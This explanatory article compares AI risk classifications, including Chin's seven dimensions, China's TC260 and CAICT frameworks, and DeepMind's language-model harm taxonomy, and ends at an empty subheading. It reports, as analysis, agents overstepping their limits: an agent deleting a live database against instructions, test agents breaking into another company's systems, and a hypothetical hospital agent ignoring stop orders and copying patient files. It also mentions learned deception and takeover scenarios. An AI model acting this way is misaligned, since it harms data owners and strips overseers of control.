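# How AI risks are classified: security, ethical and loss-of-control categories

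## What AI risk classifications sort, and by which criteria

A classification, or taxonomy, of AI risks sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm into categories. Governments, companies and researchers have written many, most of them after 2020. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74. Three categories recur: threats to security, ethical wrongs, and loss of human control over AI systems.

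A security risk threatens a state, public order, or a person's life, property or data. For example, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has documented attackers since April 2025 who use AI to imitate the voices of senior officials, win the trust of the people they contact, and then try to access accounts or money. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, includes this case.

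An ethical risk is the risk that a system wrongs people, as when a lending model turns applicants down because of their ethnic origin.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The World Internet Conference gives a minor example from July 2025, when an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. Many writers reserve the term for more serious cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, applies it to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

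Risk classifications help people make decisions. MIT Sloan lists three groups of users for Slattery and colleagues' repository: policymakers writing regulations, auditors deciding what an assessment should cover, and academics looking for gaps in research. A shared list also helps people avoid misunderstanding one another. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and fixing the leak would not reduce surveillance.

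Money and attention are limited, so people also have to prioritize risks. The World Internet Conference proposes doing this by urgency and potential consequences. It suggests quick containment for harm that spreads fast but stays local, and long-term monitoring for harm that builds up slowly across a society. It wants developers to test for dangers before release where the harm could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse. It proposes routine management for all other risks.

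The choice of categories can determine which risks are tested at all. One AI developer's safety framework tracks a risk only if it meets four conditions. The risk must be plausible, with a causal pathway that testers can simulate, and catastrophic. It must be "net new", which means that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools. The damage must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions exclude bias in a hiring model, however many people the model rejects. The framework also leaves out loss of control, persuasion, and radiological and nuclear risks without explaining which condition they fail, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the developer a score of 10 per cent for how it justifies its exclusions.

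### Risk, hazard and harm

Harm is damage, such as a death, a lost job or a leaked medical record. A hazard is a possible source of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", so an unlikely disaster and a frequent minor injury can both be serious risks.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, places an event between the hazard and the harm. In the case of biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with biological capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the harm is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it is dual-use, meaning that the same model can help medical research and causes harm only if someone misuses it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event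 or activity that could cause harm, so the release would also be a hazard. A reader comparing lists of "AI risks" may therefore find the same danger twice, once as a capability and once as its result.

### Five criteria for sorting

One criterion is **who or what is harmed**, which may be a person, a company, an ethnic group, a state or humanity as a whole. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale of scope, which runs from a single person through a region or group to the whole human population, and then to nearly all future generations.

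Some classifications sort risks by the kind of harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a scheme by Shelby and colleagues with five kinds, including allocative harms, in which people lose out on opportunities or resources, and interpersonal harms. Such a scheme helps identify what victims need, but it doesn't distinguish damage done by a criminal from damage caused by a programming error.

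Slattery and colleagues sort AI risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arises before or after developers release the system. Other schemes sort risks by where in the technology they originate. The Risk Atlas, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) summarises, groups risks by five origins: the training data, the use of the trained model, its output, the behaviour of agents, and non-technical sources.

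Grey and Segerie sort risks by **severity** into three levels. Individual and local risks affect particular people or communities, through biased hiring or leaks of personal data, for example. Catastrophic risks affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery. Existential risks would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Chin sets a much lower bar for "catastrophic", such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. A disaster that killed five million people and affected few others would meet Chin's bar but fall far short of a tenth of humanity, even though it would be too large to count as local. Grey and Segerie note that, because nobody can learn from an extinction, some researchers want to give priority to preventing improbable but irreversible disasters alongside work on present harms.

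The World Internet Conference rates five areas of risk by both strength of evidence and severity. It finds many incidents and strong evidence for criminal misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks. The evidence is weakest for catastrophic and existential risks, where the possible damage is greatest. The conference finds little real-world exposure to these risks and relies mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement.

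The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards held about 2,700 records for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025. It collects them from media reports, so the increase may partly reflect more news coverage. The monitor is also of very limited use for assessing a harm that would happen only once.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Most schemes pick one or two criteria and build categories from them. Chin instead describes each risk by its value on seven dimensions.

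*Intent* is whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. *Competency* is whether the AI system succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did want. *Entity* is whether the risk comes from humans, an AI system, or the two in combination. *Polarity* is whether the harm comes from a single agent's act or arises between several agents, with no one able to trace the cause to any one of them.

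*Linearity* concerns the chain of events. In a linear chain, one step leads to the next, while a non-linear chain has feedback loops or cascades. For non-linear chains, Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex and tightly coupled systems, small failures can interact and cause a catastrophe even though each part seems to work. Chin's example is a minor disruption that brings down a highly optimised global supply chain.

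*Reach* is internalised if the damage stays mostly with those directly involved in the activity, and externalised if it falls on third parties, as with pollution. *Order* separates direct effects from the further effects they cause. If automation causes mass unemployment, the unemployment is a first-order effect and the resulting political instability is a second-order one.

The values are meant to point to remedies. Chin recommends customer identity checks against intentional harm, capability tests against harm from competent systems, and analysis of interactions as well as single components against non-linear harm. Chin rates six catastrophic risks as follows.

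| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
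| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

Loss of control can be sudden, when one superintelligent system takes over, or gradual, when many systems slowly displace people from the economy and from decisions. The table shows that the two kinds differ in intent, entity, polarity and linearity. A measure against the sudden kind, such as halting development at a dangerous level of capability, would do little against the gradual kind, because the hazard there is useful AI that people want.

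Chin's rating of sudden loss of control as internalised is hard to accept, because the scenario given for it ends in human extinction, which is not "confined to those directly involved". The ratings for gradual loss of control are also inconsistent, with competency and order both "variable" in Chin's discussion but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The seven dimensions do not include severity, presumably because all six risks are catastrophic, or strength of evidence. They also omit the kind of wrong done to a victim, which limits the method's usefulness for studying ethical risks.

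### Three labels for different questions, and two tests

The categories "security", "ethical" and "loss of control" sort AI risks by different criteria, so a single risk can fit more than one. Security risks are grouped by what is under threat, and ethical risks by the wrong that someone suffers. Loss of control describes a way for harm to come about, without specifying who is hurt or in what way.

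A single risk can belong to the security, ethical and loss-of-control categories at once. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital bypasses its access limits, keeps going after the staff tell it to stop, and copies patients' files to an outside server. The patients' data are no longer secure, the breach wrongs them by invading their privacy, and the staff have lost control of the agent.

Such overlap is a defect if a scheme is expected to place each risk in only one category. This is one of two usual tests of a scheme, and the other is that its categories cover every risk. Overlap leads to double counting, or to two agencies each leaving a case to the other. If the categories leave a risk out, no one is responsible for it.

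The tests of full coverage and non-overlapping categories conflict. Slattery and colleagues observe that many taxonomies aim for full coverage but let risks fall into several categories, while others are short and tidy but leave some risks out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its own categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

Categories often overlap when a scheme changes criterion partway through. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, but its first area, misuse and criminal risks, is named for a cause, and its last, catastrophic and existential risks, for the scale of harm. A criminal's use of AI to learn how to make a pathogen would fit both. The Conference accepts this overlap and notes that one incident often involves several areas.

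*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents a taxonomy of the risks of AI agents at work, with 15 categories and 44 sub-categories, and formally tests it for overlap and coverage. The researchers tested for overlap by comparing the wording of the names and definitions, then their meaning, since two categories can use different words for much the same thing. To check coverage, they compared the taxonomy with ten established classifications. None fully matched its categories for operational failures and strategic failures; eight had no operational category at all, and seven had no strategic one. This is good evidence that the older schemes miss some workplace risks, but it cannot show that the new one covers them all.

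A classification can also pass both tests easily by adding a category called "other". Slattery and colleagues do this in their classification by cause, where "other" contains 21 per cent of the risks they coded. They use it partly for risks that arise between people and AI systems, where the question of which was responsible has no good answer.

### Three examples

Three cases will serve to compare the schemes in practice:

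- **A.** A hospital chatbot reveals a patient's record to a stranger.
- **B.** A hiring model rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group.
- **C.** AI agents under test break into another company's computers, much as an OpenAI agent did at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

Assume that nobody attacked the chatbot, that the employer did not want to discriminate, and that the testers did not order the break-in.

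Sorting by kind of harm groups A with C, because in both, information or computers are open to someone who has no right to them. B is a separate category, unfair treatment. Sorting by Chin's competency instead groups A with B, because the chatbot and the hiring model failed at what people wanted from them, while the agents in C succeeded at something nobody wanted. A security team using the first grouping would take on A and C and might never see B. An engineer using the second would look for errors in A and B, and for limits on what the agents can do in C.

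A and B plausibly get the same value on all seven of Chin's dimensions. Both can be read as unintended failures of a single AI system that directly affected, through a short chain of events, people who were dealing with it. But the patient lost her privacy, while the applicants lost a fair chance at a job, and different laws and remedies apply to the two cases.

C is hard to classify by intent. The testers meant no harm, so by their intentions it was an accident. But Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and they allow the cause to be an AI system. If the agents broke in as a step towards their goal, C is intentional by that definition.

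All three cases fall into Grey and Segerie's lowest severity level, since each affects particular people or organisations. The World Internet Conference nevertheless puts incidents like C, in which models under test crossed their boundaries and affected real systems, under catastrophic and existential risks. It sorts them by what they might lead to, rather than by the damage already done, which would not put them in that category.

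## Security of the state, society and the person: China's official schemes

Chinese government research institutes and standards committees have published AI risk schemes since 2018. Most put ethics and loss of control under the general heading of security. These white papers and frameworks are not binding, but regulators can turn parts of them into technical standards and rules.

### The white papers of 2018 and 2019

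The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a white paper on AI security in 2018. The excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) contain three groups of risks:

- Cyberspace security risks include weak points in networks and software, biased or leaked data, faulty or opaque algorithms, and harmful content.
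- Societal security risks include structural unemployment, its effects on ethics and morality, and injury to people.
- National security risks include dangers to military security and to the political system, for example from AI in military operations or in public opinion.

CAICT groups risks by what they threaten, starting with cyberspace and moving outwards. It argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, problems in cyberspace will spread more directly to society and national politics. There is no separate group for risks to individuals, so bodily injury counts as a societal risk and a leak of private data counts as a cyberspace risk.

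The hospital chatbot (example A) and the hiring model (example B) therefore both fall under data security, the chatbot for disclosing private data and the hiring model probably for biased training data. The agents that broke into another company's computers (example C) are harder to place. CAICT's cybersecurity entry covers vulnerabilities, backdoors and malicious applications of AI, but the testers had no malicious purpose.

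CAICT also includes the use of AI *for* security in its scope. Some uses are ordinary technical defences, such as detecting intruders and preventing data leaks. Others are censoring online content and monitoring public opinion, which CAICT recommends as ways to improve "social governance capabilities" and protect national security.

A year later, a working group under TC260, the national standards committee for information security, wrote a white paper on AI security standards. The preface, as translated by CSET (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University, names five fields in which AI brings risks: national security, ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy protection. Two of the five concern the person, and ethics has the same standing as national security.

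The five fields are not divided by a single criterion. The nation and the person can be harmed, cybersecurity is a technical field, and ethics concerns the wrong done. The chatbot's leak fits at least three of the fields, while the hiring model fits only ethics. The list is good evidence of which concerns the drafters recognised in 2019. It is weak evidence of how they ranked those concerns, because it is a single sentence in a preface and the working group goes on to concentrate on the security of AI systems themselves.

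### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from attackers). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. CSET's translator used "security" for most of the 2019 white paper and defaulted to it where the right word was debatable. TC260 prefers "safety" in the English titles of its later frameworks, although *anquan* becomes "security" in the committee's own name, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

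A reader therefore can't tell from the English word whether a Chinese author means accidents or deliberate attacks. Counting how often "safety" and "security" appear in a translation would mainly measure the translator's habits. The single Chinese word also makes it natural to put a chatbot's invented answers and a hacker's attack under one heading, whereas an English-speaking institution might assign them to separate teams.

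English-language writers often treat AI safety and AI ethics as two fields. In Chinese, ethical risks can be one kind of *anquan* risk, and TC260 classified them that way in 2024. This classification brings discrimination into documents that security regulators use, and it may encourage them to see discrimination more as a hazard to control than as a wrong for which someone can claim redress.

Chinese authors still distinguish between kinds of *anquan*. In its *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* (2026), CAICT contrasts the *anquan* of AI with that of networks and data. It finds that AI risks arise in more varied places and are harder to test for, that defences are still at an exploratory stage, and that older management methods are poorly suited to them.

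### Framework 1.0: two top categories

On 9 September 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a much fuller scheme, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It has 26 entries, split evenly between inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use.

| Top category | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Unexplainable outputs, discrimination, invented facts |
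| Inherent | Data | Collection without consent, poisoned training data, leaks of personal information |
| Inherent | AI systems | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, foreign export restrictions |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, leaks of business secrets, automated cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | Errors in self-driving or medical diagnosis, help for criminals, help in making weapons |
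| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their tastes, and "cognitive warfare" |
| Application | Ethical | Social discrimination, disruption of the social order, AI that becomes uncontrollable |

Secondary sources disagree about how many top categories version 1.0 has. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists three, the third being "derivative" risks to society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists two. The text of version 1.0 has only the two categories in the table, which supports SESEC's count. Geopolitechs probably attributed version 2.0's categories to version 1.0, since two of its examples, the electricity use of data centres and students' loss of creativity, do not appear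 among the risks in version 1.0.

The top categories sort risks by origin. TC260 divides application risks into three groups by where the harm occurs (in networks, in the physical world and the economy, or in people's minds) and adds a fourth defined by the kind of wrong done. As a result, discrimination appears in four of the seven groups. The hiring model belongs both under models and algorithms, as a technical defect, and under ethical risks, as a social harm.

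For ethical risks, TC260 recommends filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health and several other characteristics. These steps could make the model fairer, but they don't give a rejected applicant a way to appeal.

Version 1.0 classifies help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a real-world risk. TC260 is concerned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or obtain such weapons. Uncontrollable AI is classified as an ethical risk, described as systems that might one day acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The only relevant countermeasure in the ethical group is emergency management for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. This could limit the damage from a faulty system in a power grid, but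 it is a weak safeguard against a system trying to seize control.

Example C falls between two entries. The entry on cyberattacks covers people who use AI to attack, but these agents acted without such an order. The entry on uncontrollable AI fits better, since the agents gained access to outside resources on their own, but TC260 placed that risk "in the future".

### Framework 2.0: a third category and five grades

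TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It kept the categories of inherent and application risks and added derivative risks, which arise from AI's effects on society and the environment as adoption spreads. For a call-centre chatbot, poisoned training data would be an inherent risk, a fraudster's use of the chatbot an application risk, and mass unemployment among call-centre staff a derivative risk.

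The new category includes some of the concerns that CAICT called societal in 2018. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes passages on falling demand for traditional labour, on the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, and on users who become emotionally dependent on human-like products. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies the erosion of independent learning and research as another addition, and counts nearly thirty risks in all.

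Discrimination again fits more than one category. SESEC lists the amplification of bias as a derivative risk, which suits the cumulative effect of many biased systems on a society. But a fault in the training data of one hiring model is closer to an inherent risk.

Version 2.0 still classifies weapons as an application risk, but explains the risk in more detail. It describes how models learn basic weapons knowledge from broad training data and how some systems also search outside documents as they answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training takes in dual-use knowledge. They use the usual label CBRN, although the passage they quote names missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but not radiological ones.

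The explanation of the risk changed more between versions 1.0 and 2.0 than the remedy did. The recommendation Sheehan and Singer quote, to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training, was already in version 1.0. Such filtering would not stop a system from finding the same information in an outside document, which is one of the two routes that version 2.0 describes.

The phrase "loss of control" can mislead readers of version 2.0. TC260 uses it for weapons, to mean that states lose control over who has dangerous knowledge, which is a matter of misuse by people. The loss of human control over AI itself is a separate entry, now among the derivative risks, where TC260 writes that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make a sudden leap in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. A sudden leap by one system fits poorly in a category for social side effects, and the gradual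 loss of control that Chin describes would fit better.

TC260 gives loss of control more weight than its position in the list suggests. It added preventing loss of control to the framework's governing principles, and a new appendix requires that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law and cybersecurity expert at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates, according to Sheehan and Singer.

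Version 2.0 ranks risks with a grading system separate from the categories, based on three factors: the AI system's level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale. SESEC lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A simple hiring model used by one shop would presumably receive a lower grade than the same model used by a national job agency, because the scale differs. An agent that can plan a break-in would score higher on intelligence than the hiring model.

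These factors measure danger only indirectly, since none of them is a probability or an amount of damage, but a regulator can assess them before anyone is harmed. SESEC describes the change from version 1.0 as a move from grading AI systems to grading AI risks. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because all three factors still describe a system and its use.

The factors are also too general for an inspector to apply directly, and TC260 asks the regulators of each sector to adapt them. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classification and grading.

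### Framework 3.0 and the rules for agents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. It has the same three top categories, although inconsistent English translations may obscure this. Its table of contents uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the third category, and the World Internet Conference calls the first category "endogenous" instead of "inherent".

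The main change concerns agents, which have their own appendix on risk management. TC260 explains in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that dangers in cyberspace now spread to the physical world. In an interview in Hangzhou Net's *AI Safety Governance Is Upgraded Again!* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the same reason for treating agents and embodied AI, such as robots, separately. Wen added that the framework is guidance, but that regulators can judge companies against it.

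TC260's wording on loss of control has also shifted from the future towards the present. In 2024 it described uncontrollable AI as a risk "in the future", and in 2025 it said that nobody could rule it out. In the 2026 preface, it describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves, as a trend that has already appeared. It calls for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceed human foresight and control.

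Before version 3.0 appeared, however, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Example C is easier to classify under the rules China introduced for agents in 2026. Forkast quotes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, on three risks of agents with high autonomy and wide permissions: privacy leakage, unauthorised operations and "loss of behavioral control". The break-in is an example of the second and third. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that TC260 issued security guidelines for companies in July, which require a security assessment before an agent goes into use.

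CAICT sorts some of the same risks differently. In February 2026 it added a "frontier safety" section to its tests of AI models, which AI Safety in China describes as covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT groups misuse with loss of control because both depend on advanced capabilities, whereas TC260 put them in separate categories in version 2.0. CAICT's interest in such behaviour has varied. ChinAI notes that CAICT's first tests, in April 2024, included an "appeal for power", but that its early 2025 update reported only on invented answers.

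Some Chinese researchers still prefer two categories. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing classifications as fragmented. They divide the risks of language models into inherent and application risks, and rate each as high, medium or low. They trace these risks to a model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world. The division suits an engineer examining one model, but mass unemployment does not fit obviously into either category.

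### AI as non-traditional security

Security scholars call threats such as epidemics and cybercrime "non-traditional" because they are not military attacks by a state. *Beyond Dualism* (Qi, 2025), a study of international relations over AI by a scholar at Peking University, lists the term among its keywords and gives reasons to think of AI as a non-traditional threat.

Traditional threat analysis focuses on an opponent's capabilities, intentions and visible posture. After the Cold War, international relations scholars paid more attention to cross-border dangers, such as climate change and organised crime, and began to borrow methods from the study of risk. Qi argues that AI needs the same approach. Neural networks are opaque and can respond unpredictably, so they can cause unintended harm that a single state cannot easily prevent. Rival states may therefore want to cooperate against an AI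 danger even though they do not trust each other.

The label does not cover all AI risks. A state that attacks with autonomous weapons is a traditional threat, and both CAICT and Qi include military uses among the most serious risks.

"Non-traditional" describes where a danger comes from, not how strong the evidence for it is. Cybercrime, for example, is non-traditional but thoroughly documented. A war started by an AI command system misreading a radar signal would be a traditional danger, but the case for expecting one is largely speculative.

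Qi's own classification sorts risks by their level and by how easily people can identify them. When a risk is high, states tend to cooperate on controls if it is easy to identify, and to race or confront each other if it is hard to identify. Low risks lead to joint development if they are easy to identify, and to cautious separation if they are not. Ease of identification is close to strength of evidence, but Qi is mainly interested in whether testing can find a fault early. Testing can find data leaks relatively easily, but slow effects on society and ethics are hard to detect.

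Qi ranks leaks of health records, as in example A, among the higher risks because they can cause political, economic and social shocks. Bias in recruitment, as in example B, ranks lower because greater transparency can reduce it.

"Bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case and setting limits that nobody may cross, gives Chinese writers another reason to plan for dangers that have little evidence behind them. In *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025), Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, applies it to AI with the metaphor of a Chernobyl accident and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. This approach lets a government act before anyone has settled whether a risk is speculative. But people can imagine a worst case for almost any technology, so governments need some other way to decide how much to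 spend on each. The worst case for AI is also poorly defined. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese writing.

### Digital, physical and political security

Western researchers also sorted AI risks by type of security in 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, has three categories. Digital security covers automated hacking and phishing, and attacks on AI systems. Physical security includes attacks with drones and attacks on self-driving cars. Political security covers mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos.

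The resemblance to CAICT's three groups is partly superficial. Brundage and colleagues consider only harm that someone intends, so they leave out accidents and unemployment, which CAICT includes. Examples A, B and C would not count, because nobody meant to cause harm. Their scheme suits a police force or security team that needs to anticipate attackers, but would be a poor guide for a hospital buying a chatbot.

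The two also differ on whose security is at stake in politics. CAICT is concerned with the security of the political system and recommends using AI to monitor public opinion to protect the country. Brundage and colleagues want to protect citizens' privacy and truthful public debate, so they regard a government's use of AI to watch its people as a threat, especially in authoritarian states.

### The state's interests and the person's

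This contrast supports a general objection to security categories, that they put the state's interests before the person's. TC260's Framework 1.0 provides further evidence by including "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. The framework's inherent risks also include foreign export restrictions, which are a problem for China's industry and have little to do with any flaw in AI. Sheehan and Singer see a political interest in the fear of losing control over AI as well, since AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control.

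However, the same documents protect individuals in some detail. TC260 requires developers to respect users' rights to control their data, know how it is used and make choices about it. It also wants strict measures against systems that profile people from their questions, and it lists the grounds on which AI must not discriminate. In 2018, CAICT called for a personal information law drawing on the European Union's data protection rules. Under the 2026 rules for agents, users must keep "the right to know" and the final decision over what an agent does, according to Forkast.

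The reply is convincing about coverage. Framework 1.0 includes both Examples A and B, and a scheme covering only risks to the state would not need to include a biased hiring model. But the number of entries about individuals does not show how much effort regulators put into each. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs in a supplementary role. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar finding by Zou and colleagues that the common feature of Chinese AI regulation is an emphasis on content safety.

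The binding rules therefore show the priority given to the state more clearly than the categories do, because a government could use the same categories but enforce the entries on privacy and discrimination first.

No entry in Framework 1.0's list of risks names a government as a possible source of harm to its own citizens, and different enforcement would not close this gap. The list mentions government staff only as people who might leak work secrets by typing them into an AI service. A person whom the police wrongly flagged with an AI monitoring system could perhaps appeal to the entry on labelling people and treating them in a discriminatory way. But that entry's countermeasures are filtering data and checking outputs, which would make the monitoring more accurate without limiting whom the police may monitor.

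## Ethical and social harms: DeepMind's taxonomy of language-model risks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced one of the first detailed lists of the harms that language models can cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. Unlike TC260's Framework 1.0, the list includes surveillance and censorship. DeepMind revised the list a year later in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022).

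Many later lists of ethical risks are based on DeepMind's taxonomy. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes it as the most widely cited in the literature, and Slattery and colleagues built part of their own classification on it. The original is now mainly of historical interest. It was finished in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and much of its evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-3 and other early models.

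### Six areas of risk

| Area (2021 names) | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces injustice in its training text | GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers true but sensitive information | The chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers |
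| Misinformation harms | The model produces false or misleading statements | A chatbot tells a user with symptoms of an aneurysm that it is probably a hangover |
| Malicious uses | A person uses the model to cause harm | A fraudster generates emails that seem to come from the victim's family |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human | An anxious user relies on a chatbot as a qualified therapist |
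| Automation, access and environmental harms | Wide use spreads costs and benefits unevenly | Customer-service staff lose their jobs or get more monotonous work |

GPT-3's associations and Lee Luda's leaks are real cases, and the other examples are hypothetical.

Weidinger and colleagues sort risks mainly by how the harm comes about. A false news story counts as misinformation if the model made a factual error, and as malicious use if someone asked for a false story. Readers may be equally deceived either way, but a more accurate model would prevent only the error.

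The hiring model (example B) belongs under discrimination, where the researchers discuss almost the same case. They also describe a recruitment model at Amazon that marked down CVs containing the word "women", as in "women's chess club". Developers corrected for the word, but the bias persisted because the training data reflected the company's past hiring. Amazon had too few records of successful female applicants to retrain the model, and abandoned the project.

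The hospital chatbot (example A) is an information hazard, although how well it fits the category depends on where the record came from. The main concern in 2021 was that a model would memorise personal data during training and later repeat them. A chatbot that looks up the record in a hospital database does the same harm, but removing private data from the training set would not prevent it.

Example C does not clearly fit anywhere in the taxonomy. The entry on cyberattacks covers a person who asks a model for malicious code, but the testers in example C did not ask the agents to break in.

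### Observed, anticipated and excluded risks

DeepMind's researchers labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". In the 2022 version, an observed risk is one with evidence from language models, and an anticipated risk is one that has not yet appeared but seems likely enough to deserve attention. The labels do not rank risks by severity.

A risk can count as "observed" even if no one has been hurt. One piece of evidence for medical misinformation is a test in which doctors asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". No real patient received the advice.

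In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues classed all four malicious uses as "anticipated". The following year they moved disinformation to "observed", citing a student who had used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news and a finding that people could not tell generated articles from human ones. Fraud, help with cyberattacks, and surveillance remained "anticipated". Fraud has since become common. In the incident records that *The AI Model Risk Catalog* analyses, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of cases, though these include faked videos as well as text.

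The researchers excluded risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art", and referred readers to other work on existential risk and AI safety. This was a decision about scope, and they did not argue that such risks were unreal.

A few of the included risks nevertheless come close to loss of control. Weidinger and colleagues warn that people may give up effective control by trusting chatbots "blindly", and they cite an experiment in which two negotiating programs learned to deceive each other, though nobody had designed them to. The "several years" used to exclude other risks have also already passed, since agents like those in example C now exist.

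Later researchers filled some of the taxonomy's gaps. In 2023, DeepMind added three layers at which harm can arise: the model's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on society. Slattery and colleagues added a seventh area for failures and limitations of the AI system itself.

The seventh area makes a large difference to the statistics. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* sorted developers' descriptions of risks with both schemes. DeepMind's had no category for purely technical failures, so many of these were placed under "representation and toxicity", bringing its share to 62 per cent. With the seventh area available, the share for discrimination and toxicity fell to 44 per cent.

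*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that such taxonomies are too broad for assessing a particular product. False information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics but a low one when the user wants help with a story. An assessor can use a taxonomy as a reminder to consider false information, but still has to work out how much it matters for the product.

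### Privacy, discrimination and fairness

A privacy violation concerns who has access to information about a person. The leak in example A wrongs the patient even if the chatbot reveals every other patient's record too, and even if the stranger never uses the information.

Discrimination means treating someone worse than others because of a trait such as sex, religion or age. A rejected applicant usually cannot detect it from their own case alone, because they would need to compare it with the model's decisions about other people.

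Fairness is broader than discrimination and concerns whether a procedure distributes opportunities and mistakes in a way that people can justify to those affected. A hiring model that marks down CVs in an unusual file format is unfair, but it doesn't discriminate against an ethnic group unless members of that group use the format more often. Weidinger and colleagues note that a language model may work less well for people of a particular social class or education level. Anti-discrimination law typically doesn't cover these traits, so the people affected may have no legal remedy.

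Protecting people from one of these wrongs can expose them to another. To test a model for ethnic discrimination, a developer often needs to know people's ethnicity, which means collecting more private data about the minority the test is meant to protect. Filters for offensive language create a similar conflict, because they wrongly flag text in African American English more often than other text.

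#### Two measures of fair hiring

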